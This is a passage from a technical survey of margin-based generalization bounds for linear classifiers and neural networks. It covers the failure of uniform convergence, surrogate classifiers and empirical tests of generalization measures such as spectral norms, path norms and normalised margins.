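| Maximum margin | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.94 | 100% | 0.02% |
| Weaker signal part | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.86 | 96% | 6% |
| Memorising only | 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 86% | 50% |
| Signal only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 51% | 0% |
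| Reversed signal part | −0.51 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 47% | 99.98% |

Two classifiers in the table reach about half of the maximum margin, but one never errs and the other almost always does. However, any classifier whose margin is more than 1/√(1 + κ) times the maximum must have a positive signal part, because a classifier without signal can reach at most that fraction of the maximum.

Glasgow and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For κ between δ and 1/δ, where δ is any fixed positive number, there are constants ε and c such that, if d is at least cn, then with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ⁿ every classifier with at least 1 − ε times the maximum margin has

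test error ≤ exp(−n/(36dσ⁴)) + exp(−n/8).

The paper calls this an extremal margin bound. The constant ε has to shrink with κ, because at κ = 0.01 a classifier that only memorises already reaches 99.5% of the maximum margin. The constant 36 is also loose. For the example in the table, the bound is 70%, while exp(−m²/2) is 0.15%. In return, the theorem only requires d to be a constant multiple of n, a weaker condition than in earlier analyses of the maximum-margin classifier.

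The last row of the table shows why uniform convergence fails below κ = 1. Take a training set S for the signal μ and reverse the signal in every example, keeping the noise and the labels. The result is a typical training set for the signal −μ, and the maximum-margin classifier on it has its signal part reversed. This classifier also fits the original S, because its margin there is −α + β/√κ, which is positive exactly when κ < 1. But its error on fresh inputs with signal μ is nearly 100%. Any class of classifiers that works for both signals must include such classifiers, so a one-sided bound over the class must be close to 1.

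Glasgow and colleagues extend the argument to bounds of the form G/γᵖ, where γ is the normalised training margin and G does not depend on the classifier. The classical bound has p = 1, and the faster bounds for separable data have p = 2, up to logarithms. In the idealised calculation, the reversed classifier reaches a share r = (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) of the maximum margin γ*. If the bound is valid for it, then G/(rγ*)ᵖ is at least about 1, and so

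G/γ*ᵖ ≥ rᵖ, approximately.

In the example, this is 47% for p = 1 and 22% for p = 2, while the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies 0.02% of fresh inputs. As κ goes to zero, the guarantee becomes vacuous for every p. More examples or better constants cannot repair it while κ stays fixed.

When dσ² is much larger than 1, the term 2RB/(γ√n) in the classical bound is about 2/√(1 + κ) for the maximum-margin classifier. This is below 1 only when κ exceeds 3, and it reaches 0.1 at κ ≈ 400. In general, the classical bound requires n‖μ‖² to be much larger than dσ². The tail-probability bound requires only that n‖μ‖⁴ be much larger than dσ⁴, which is a weaker condition when ‖μ‖ > σ.

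### Thresholds for XOR data

The same paper studies a version of the XOR data with signals μ₁ and μ₂ of length 1 and noise perpendicular to both. The network has two layers, fixed output weights of ±1 and the activation max(0, z)ʰ with h between 1 and 2, where h = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU.

In this setting, if κ is above κ_gen and d is at least cn, then with high probability every network close enough to the maximum margin has an error of at most exp(−1/(cσ²)). If κ is below κ_gen, some network just as close to the maximum margin has an error of exactly 1/2. Uniform convergence fails whenever κ is between κ_gen and 4. In the same range, no bound of the form G/γᵖ can fall below a positive constant on the maximum-margin network. This last result requires the class to contain all near-maximum-margin networks, which is a stronger requirement than in the linear case.

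A rough calculation recovers both thresholds. Suppose each neuron serves one of the four clusters. It can carry that cluster's signal and the noise of its n/4 examples, so by the linear calculation it responds to each of them with strength √(1 + 4/κ). Alternatively, each neuron can ignore the signal and memorise the noise of a whole class, n/2 examples, with strength √(2/κ). That response is weaker, but twice as many neurons respond to each example. The two networks have equal margins when

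2·(2/κ)^(h/2) = (1 + 4/κ)^(h/2), which gives κ_gen = 2^(1 + 2/h) − 4.

This agrees with the equation that Glasgow and colleagues state for the threshold. For h = 1.5, κ_gen is about 1.04.

The threshold of 4 comes from swapping μ₁ and μ₂, which reverses every label. A network trained on the swapped data still fits the original examples if κ is below 4, because its memorised response, proportional to 2/√κ, then outweighs the misleading signal response, proportional to √κ/2.

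For the ordinary ReLU, κ_gen is also 4, so there is no range in which near-maximum-margin networks generalise and uniform convergence fails. The result depends on an activation that few practitioners use. It also assumes that training comes close to the maximum margin, which nobody has proved for gradient descent on these networks. The result concerns dimensions well above the number of examples. When n is much larger than d, uniform convergence works for both data models, as Wei and colleagues' bound for the XOR data illustrates.

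### Why the tail-probability bound escapes

A uniform convergence bound excludes one collection of data sets with small total probability, and must hold for every classifier in the class on every other data set. The noise-negated set S′ is an ordinary data set, unusual only in relation to the classifier trained on S, so no single collection of small probability can contain S′ for every S.

We fix the weights before drawing a fresh input, so the tail-probability bound involves no maximum over classifiers. Each classifier can have its own set of unlucky inputs, and we need only the probability of that set. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the classifier misclassifies a fresh input with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵. It would misclassify all 100 examples in a fresh sample with probability about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰, although it does misclassify every example in S′.

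The expected margin also distinguishes classifiers that the training margin does not. It is 0.51 for the maximum-margin classifier in the table and −0.51 for the one with the reversed signal part, for which the tail-probability bound gives no guarantee. Besides using fresh data or analysing training, we can get a guarantee from the extremal margin theorem, because we can check on the training set whether a classifier is close to the maximum margin, at least for linear classifiers.

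This result depends on the assumed noise model. If fresh inputs sometimes repeat or nearly repeat training inputs, their noise is no longer independent of the weights, and the memorised noise can again affect predictions on them.

Bartlett and Long prove, for a regression problem, that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. They study least-norm linear regression, which picks the shortest w that fits all the noisy training labels exactly. Their result covers any error bound computed only from the learned function, the number of examples and the failure probability, whether or not it comes from uniform convergence. The bound must hold for all distributions with suitably scaled sub-Gaussian inputs and labels, and it must not grow by more than a constant factor when the number of examples at most doubles. For any such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which least-norm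 regression comes within order 1/√n of the best possible error, while for most n the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same learned functions. In one, a large pool of Gaussian inputs is drawn once, and each example is an input picked from the pool with a new noisy label. If the number of draws equals the size of the pool, about 37% of the pool appears exactly once. The learned function reproduces the noisy labels of those inputs exactly, so its average error exceeds the best possible by at least 37% of the noise variance. In the other, every input is new, and fitting the noise adds little error.

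Merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels leaves the least-norm solution unchanged. The merged training set from the pool has the same distribution as a somewhat smaller set of new inputs with suitably averaged labels. A bound that holds for the pool must therefore be just as large for the new inputs, where it is far too pessimistic. The tail-probability bound avoids this problem because the expected margin depends on the distribution of fresh inputs as well as on the learned function. Bartlett and Long's theorem concerns squared error and noisy labels, so it doesn't directly cover the margin of a classifier.

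### Regularisation and surrogate classifiers

Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights. Glasgow and colleagues observe that this penalty doesn't help in their setting. In the example from the table, the memorising classifier needs a length of 0.6 to reach a training margin of 1, while the signal classifier needs a length of 1, so the penalty favours the memorising classifier. In benign overfitting for regression with noisy labels, by contrast, a stronger penalty can prevent the model from fitting the noise.

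Other penalties can favour the signal if they match its structure. Suppose the signal in Nagarajan and Kolter's example lies in a single coordinate, with n = 100 and D = 100,000, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Reaching a margin of 1 through the signal gives a penalty of 5, whereas reaching it through the noise coordinates gives a penalty of more than 100. Choosing this penalty requires knowing in advance that the signal is sparse.

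Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep uniform convergence but apply it to a simpler classifier. For any surrogate Q, the gap between the test and training errors of the learned classifier f is a sum of three differences:

[test(f) − test(Q)] + [test(Q) − train(Q)] + [train(Q) − train(f)].

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle difference. A good surrogate makes more training errors than f but has a much smaller gap.

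In the regression example, the surrogate is the least-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Its error on the noisy training labels is the noise variance, which is also the best possible test error. When the input covariance allows benign overfitting, the gap between training and test error is uniformly small over the class of surrogates, and the original fit's test error approaches this optimum.

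Negrea and colleagues give a classification example that imitates Nagarajan and Kolter's. Inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether ones outnumber zeros. The learned classifier errs only on the opposites of training inputs, which have every bit flipped, and it gets all of them wrong. With 1,000 training examples, it almost never errs on fresh inputs. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training input at random for each prediction, so it errs on a given opposite with probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 30, their bound on the gap is about 10⁻⁵.

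The surrogate method still needs a noise model. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, one natural surrogate is the signal part nμ alone. It has few parameters and a small generalisation gap, but bounding the difference between its test error and that of w still requires the Gaussian tail inequality. Another surrogate replaces all the training noise with fresh noise. The resulting random classifier has the same distribution whatever the training set, so its average gap is zero, and the decomposition reduces to the statement that its error equals the average error of w. Negrea and colleagues warn that the decomposition becomes tautological in this way when the surrogate discards too much of the training data.

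Researchers still disagree about what these examples imply for large networks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) treats uniform convergence bounds, including those based on spectral norms, as vacuous at practical scale. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, list evidence on both sides and consider it still unclear whether explanations based on such bounds apply to practical networks.

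Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as an alternative. A learner is stable if replacing one training example changes its predictions little. The strictest version, uniform stability, requires this at every possible input, and the linear example violates it. At the noise-negated copy of a training example, the margin is −28 if the example was in the training set and about 4 if it was not. A weaker version considers only the left-out example, whose margin falls from 36 to about 4 but almost always stays positive. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes classical stability bounds as often uninformative for models that fit their training data exactly, and calls for a theorem that separates the cases where stability explains good test performance from those where it cannot.

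## Margin bounds measured on trained networks

The classical bound can be computed from a trained network and its training set. Even a vacuous value can be informative if the bound rises and falls with test error across networks. Such a correlation doesn't show that large margins cause good generalisation, because another factor, such as depth, may affect both. Testing for a cause requires changing the margin while holding as much else as possible fixed.

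### Real labels and random labels

In their AlexNet experiment on CIFAR-10, Bartlett and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay, batch normalisation or any other regularisation. The product of the spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, except that it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the training margin removed this growth. The distribution of normalised margins stabilised during training even though the weights did not.

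Bartlett and colleagues made the same comparison across data sets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many methods classify with about 1% error, the normalised margins were much larger than on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the MNIST margins fell below those of CIFAR-10 and came close to those of CIFAR-10 with random labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the margins looked like those for random labels. They point out that the test error on CIFAR-100 is also large. But a network trained on CIFAR-100 does learn something, so the margins did not distinguish a hard task from one with random labels. Adding weight decay barely changed the margins, and it has little effect on test error either.

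These plots compare a few networks, and the contrast between real and random labels is extreme. Quantities unrelated to margins, such as the number of training steps needed to fit the labels, would also separate the two. The experiment shows that the normalisation puts very different tasks in a sensible order, which is a weaker result than predicting which of two networks trained on the same task will do better.

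### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, varying the number of training examples, n. They used one example per step and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With γ = 10, the first term of the classical bound is then at most 1%, and the rest depends on the weights and n. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), while the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as many examples reduces the error by a factor of 3.3 and increases the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6.

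The growth of the norms accounts for this exponent. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least like n^0.4. If the five layers contribute equally to the growth of the product, each spectral norm grows like n^0.2. The bounds also contain the distance divided by the spectral norm, which then grows like n^0.2. Multiplying this ratio by the product of the spectral norms and dividing by √n gives growth like n^0.7.

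Nagarajan and Kolter found that the growth with n remained when they chose a larger γ or measured the weights' distance from zero instead of from their initial values. They also trained two networks from the same starting point on separate samples, and the distance between the trained weights grew with n in a similar way. The trained weights therefore spread out as n grows, so no single reference point can stay close to all of them. The distance from the initial weights grew even with the squared loss, under which the weights do not diverge to infinity.

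With larger batches, the bounds depend on n more reasonably, so their growth with n comes from particular training settings. Nagarajan and Kolter still regard the failure at small batch sizes, which they saw in many other settings, as a sign of a basic problem. A bound that increases with n can be a valid upper limit, but it cannot explain why the error falls as n grows, even with a better constant.

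### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested whether such quantities can rank networks that all fit their training data. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They trained each network until its average logistic-type loss reached 0.01, because differences in loss would otherwise predict part of the generalisation gap. Repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks.

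They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table lists some results for CIFAR-10. "One choice at a time" is a second score, which compares only networks that differ in a single training choice and averages the results over the seven choices.

| Measure | τ over all pairs | Pairs in the right order | One choice at a time |
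|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | 23% | −0.43 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | 37% | −0.34 |
| One over the training margin | 0.12 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.48 | 74% | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.71 | 86% | 0.49 |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can spoil the fit to the training data.

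The spectral-norm bound orders more than three quarters of the pairs the wrong way round. Its correlation with the gap is negative for all seven choices, and for depth it is −0.91. In this collection, deeper networks had smaller gaps but larger products of norms. Dropout causes a similar problem, because it usually narrows the gap, but the norms grew as Jiang and colleagues increased it. The raw margin, taken as the 10th percentile over the training set, predicts the effect of depth well (0.76) but predicts the wrong direction for dropout (−0.59).

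The second score gives less credit to a measure that reflects only one training choice. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based on depth but otherwise random would reach a τ of 0.36, about the same as the path norm, but only 0.11 on the second score. They also tested whether a measure carries information about the generalisation gap once one or two training choices are known. The spectral-norm bound did best among the norm-based measures on this test because the test ignores the direction of the relationship. The bound tends to be smaller when the gap is larger, the opposite of what is expected from a measure of complexity.

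Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging because a theory should not fail badly anywhere in the range it is meant to cover. They evaluated 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each test, they trained ten networks under each of two set-ups that differed in one respect, then counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap across the 100 resulting pairs. They discarded set-ups whose gaps differed by no more than chance variation. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every measure was wrong every time in at least one test.

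The detailed results are more favourable. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although products of Frobenius norms sometimes grew with n, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did. The effect of width was hard to assess because width hardly changed the generalisation gap, and only 328 of 4,000 tests showed a difference larger than chance. Judging a measure by its worst case over hundreds of tests is also a severe standard, and some sharpness-based measures were right in a large fraction of those tests.

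Both studies vary the training choices and measure how the margin and the generalisation gap change. Even when only one choice varies at a time, it may affect the margin and the gap separately, without the margin affecting the gap. Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step towards identifying causes.

### Setting the margin directly

Doubts that margins explain generalisation are older than deep learning. In 1999 Leo Breiman compared AdaBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, with a variant designed to enlarge the smallest training margin. The variant achieved larger margins but had a higher test error, a result known as Breiman's dilemma. Lev Reyzin and Robert Schapire later found that the variant had used deeper trees, so the two methods had not combined equally simple classifiers.

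Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, reproduced the dilemma in neural networks by choosing the margin. They rescaled every input to the same length and, after each training step, rescaled each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm. They used a squared loss that is zero only when the network's output for every training example equals its label times a chosen target. When training succeeds, every training margin divided by the product of the layer norms has the chosen value.

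One study first repeated the comparison of Bartlett and colleagues on 1,000 MNIST digits. A network trained on real labels reached 81% accuracy on new digits and had larger spectrally normalised margins than a network trained on random labels, which reached 8%. The study then trained the random-label network with its norms held fixed and a much larger target output. Its normalised margins exceeded those of the real-label network, but its accuracy was only 10%.

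These measurements are consistent with the theorem, but they show that it cannot give a tight bound for the real-label network. The random-label network errs 90% of the time, so any valid bound on its error must be about 0.9 or more. The real-label network has smaller normalised margins, so its bound is larger still, although it errs only 19% of the time.

In a second experiment, Farhang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same 500 digits with the same target margin, and one network in each pair also learned 1,000 digits with random labels. Their normalised margins on the shared digits were nearly identical, but one network was 81% accurate and the other 35%. In a third experiment, they drew random weights until a network classified five digits correctly, then trained a second network to reproduce its outputs on those digits. Over 1,000 such pairs at each width, the average accuracies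 differed at some widths even though the margins and norms agreed.

In ordinary training, accuracy did rise with the normalised margin. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 digits and varied the size of the initial weights, the target margin or the normalised margin itself. The three curves nearly coincided when they plotted accuracy against the normalised margin, which is the target margin divided by the product of the Frobenius norms. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be, since the experimenters set the margin. However, changing the target also changes the path that training takes, and the networks and data sets were small. Together, the experiments suggest that a larger normalised margin helps when the training procedure already favours sensible functions, but cannot compensate when it does not.

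### Optimisers and rescaled weights

The normalised margin can also change when the quality of the classifier does not. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the image network ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10⁵ on small training sets and fell steadily as they added examples. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the path norm was near 0.1 at the same learning rate and showed no steady trend. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Dividing by the training margin did not remove these variations. The test error hardly differed among the three set-ups.

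Much of this instability comes from the norms. In one test, the inverse of the raw margin dropped early in training and then stayed nearly level for both optimisers, but under Adam the Frobenius norm of the weights kept rising after the network had fitted every training example.

For networks with normalisation layers, Zhang and Louis prove that the norms can grow without changing the function. Doubling the weights of a layer followed by batch normalisation leaves the output unchanged, because the normalisation divides by a standard deviation that has also doubled. Doubling 20 such layers multiplies the product of the norms by about a million and leaves every margin the same. Zhang and Louis construct two training schedules, one with a constant learning rate and one with an exponentially growing rate, that produce the same function at every step but very different weights. Including the normalisation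 layers' own Lipschitz constants in the product, as Than does, cancels this effect.

Optimisers are biased towards different solutions, and Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should depend on the optimiser when the choice of optimiser changes the learned function in a way that affects the error. They criticise measures that change by orders of magnitude when the error does not.

### Estimates from the training set alone

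Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, offer a mathematical reason for these failures. They show that if the class of classifiers is rich compared with the number of examples, no formula computed from the training set and the learned classifier can come close to the true error for every distribution and every learning algorithm.

Suppose the class can label some set of V inputs in every possible way. Let these inputs be equally likely, choose their labels by coin flips, and draw at most V/2 training examples. One learner picks at random among the labellings that fit the training set. At least half of the inputs are missing from that set, and the learner gets about half of those wrong, so its error is at least about 25%. Another learner outputs one fixed labelling whenever that labelling fits the data, and has zero error because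 the labelling happens to be correct.

An observer who sees only the training set and the learned classifier cannot tell these two cases apart, because in both the classifier is a random labelling that fits the data. No estimate can be less than 1/8 away from both 0 and 25%. Gastpar and colleagues show that any formula must fail either in this way, for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and labelling, or on learners that favour a particular labelling.

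Taking the training algorithm into account helps in estimating a network's error, but the estimate can still be inaccurate. Gastpar and colleagues consider parity functions, whose label depends on whether certain input bits contain an odd number of ones. For a family of deterministic algorithms that learn some parities well, every error estimate computed from the algorithm and the training set is off by at least 0.25 at least 32% of the time on some distribution. Small neural networks can represent parities, and some architectures provably learn a subset of them by gradient descent.

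Gastpar and colleagues take the view that these results cover spectral, Frobenius and path-norm bounds when applied to large networks, and acknowledge that others may disagree. The proof concerns all distributions together, so it does not show that a bound is loose for any particular network on any particular data set. They recommend stating which distributions or algorithms a tight bound covers. The signal-plus-noise model is an assumption about the distribution.

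### How far below 1 the bounds fall

Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on current deep-learning tasks. In 2025, Ledent and colleagues described norm-based bounds on deep networks as "largely vacuous by large margins", and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about networks with more parameters than examples. Bounds based on local Lipschitz constants consider one region of the input space at a time, but this has not solved the problem. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that the guarantees of Than and Phan (2025), which depend on a partition of the input space, are vacuous for trained models.

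For networks with one hidden layer, there are now values below 1. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure how far each neuron's weights have moved from their random starting point. For a network with a single output, their version of the path norm is

κ = Σ |aⱼ|·‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖,

where wⱼ⁰ is the initial weight vector of neuron j and aⱼ is its output weight. In a wide network most of the weight is left over from the random start, and κ ignores it in the hidden layer. It also gives little weight to movement in neurons that barely affect the output. For example, take 10,000 neurons with output weights of 0.01, and suppose that training moves 100 of them by a distance of 1. Then κ is 1, whereas the product of Frobenius norms that earlier bounds use, even when measured from the starting point,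 is 10.

Lei and Xie's bound on the Rademacher complexity has three parts. The first depends on the hidden layer's outputs at the start of training. The second is at most (2 + √5)·κ·B/√n for ReLU networks with inputs of length at most B. The third is also proportional to κ and grows with the width only as the square root of a logarithm, so widening the network from 1,000 to 100,000 neurons raises this factor by roughly 20% for ten classes. They also prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to a constant.

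With n = 50,000 and inputs of length 1, the middle part is 0.019·κ. The margin bound doubles the complexity and divides it by the training margin γ, so this part alone stays below 1 only if κ is at most about 26γ. Lei and Xie find that κ is much smaller in practice than the path norm measured from zero, and that their bounds are below 1 even for heavily overparameterised networks. They count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, which is a generous criterion for data with ten equally common classes, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

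Bounds that do not use margins or weight norms have done better on deep networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis compute a PAC-Bayes bound from the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. If that probability is high, the data are easy for the architecture. Over 19 architectures and five image data sets, their bound was non-vacuous and tracked the error as the training set grew. However, it applies to a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the data, relies on approximating the network by an infinitely wide one, and cannot reflect differences between optimisers. Zhang and Louis later found that this bound ranks MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty, whereas a PAC-Bayes measure based on weight norms gives nearly the same value for all three.

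None of these bounds comes close to the precision of an estimate from held-out data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate any network's error to within about 1.6 percentage points with 99% confidence. But as Dziugaite et al. and Gastpar et al. point out, such an estimate does not explain why the error is low.

### Are margins on new data normally distributed?

If a network's margins on held-out images of one class are normally distributed, their mean divided by their standard deviation should predict the network's error on that class.

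These experiments provide little evidence on whether this holds. Bartlett et al. and Farhang et al. analyse margins on the training set. Jiang et al. do not allow a complexity measure to use a validation set, which rules out the expected margin.

The nearest thing to a test is a model that Farhang and colleagues use to explain their results. Consider a very wide network with k layers and random Gaussian weights of scale s, and keep only the weight settings whose training margins all equal γ. The output at a new input x is then normally distributed, with mean γ·a(x) and standard deviation sᵏ·b(x), where a and b depend on x and the training data but not on γ or s. If x has label y, a randomly chosen network of this kind misclassifies it with probability

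Φ(−(γ/sᵏ)·y·a(x)/b(x)).

The ratio γ/sᵏ acts as a normalised margin, and the formula has the same shape as the tail-probability bound. However, the randomness here comes from the weights, with the input fixed, while the tail-probability bound fixes the weights and varies the input. The error also does not go to zero as the normalised margin grows, because a(x) has the wrong sign for some inputs.

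Under the model, averaging the outputs of 100 such networks divides the standard deviation by 10, so it should improve accuracy as much as a tenfold larger margin. Farhang and colleagues tested this by training groups of networks to tell even digits from odd ones. The average of many small-margin networks was as accurate as a single large-margin network, and the accuracy curves closely resembled those of the infinitely wide model. This supports a normal distribution across networks, but leaves open whether a single network's margins are normally distributed across images.

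Margins within a class are probably not normally distributed, because some images are harder than others, and a mixture of easy and hard images has a heavier lower tail than a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. For example, if margins have standard deviation 1 within each group and average 4 on the easy 90% of images and 0.5 on the hard 10%, the whole class has mean 3.65 and standard deviation 1.45. The normal formula then gives an error of 0.6%, but the true error is 3.1%, nearly all of it from the hard images.

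Testing this on real networks would need no new theory. A network with a 1% error rate makes about 100 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, which is enough to check a predicted error rate to within about 10% of its value.
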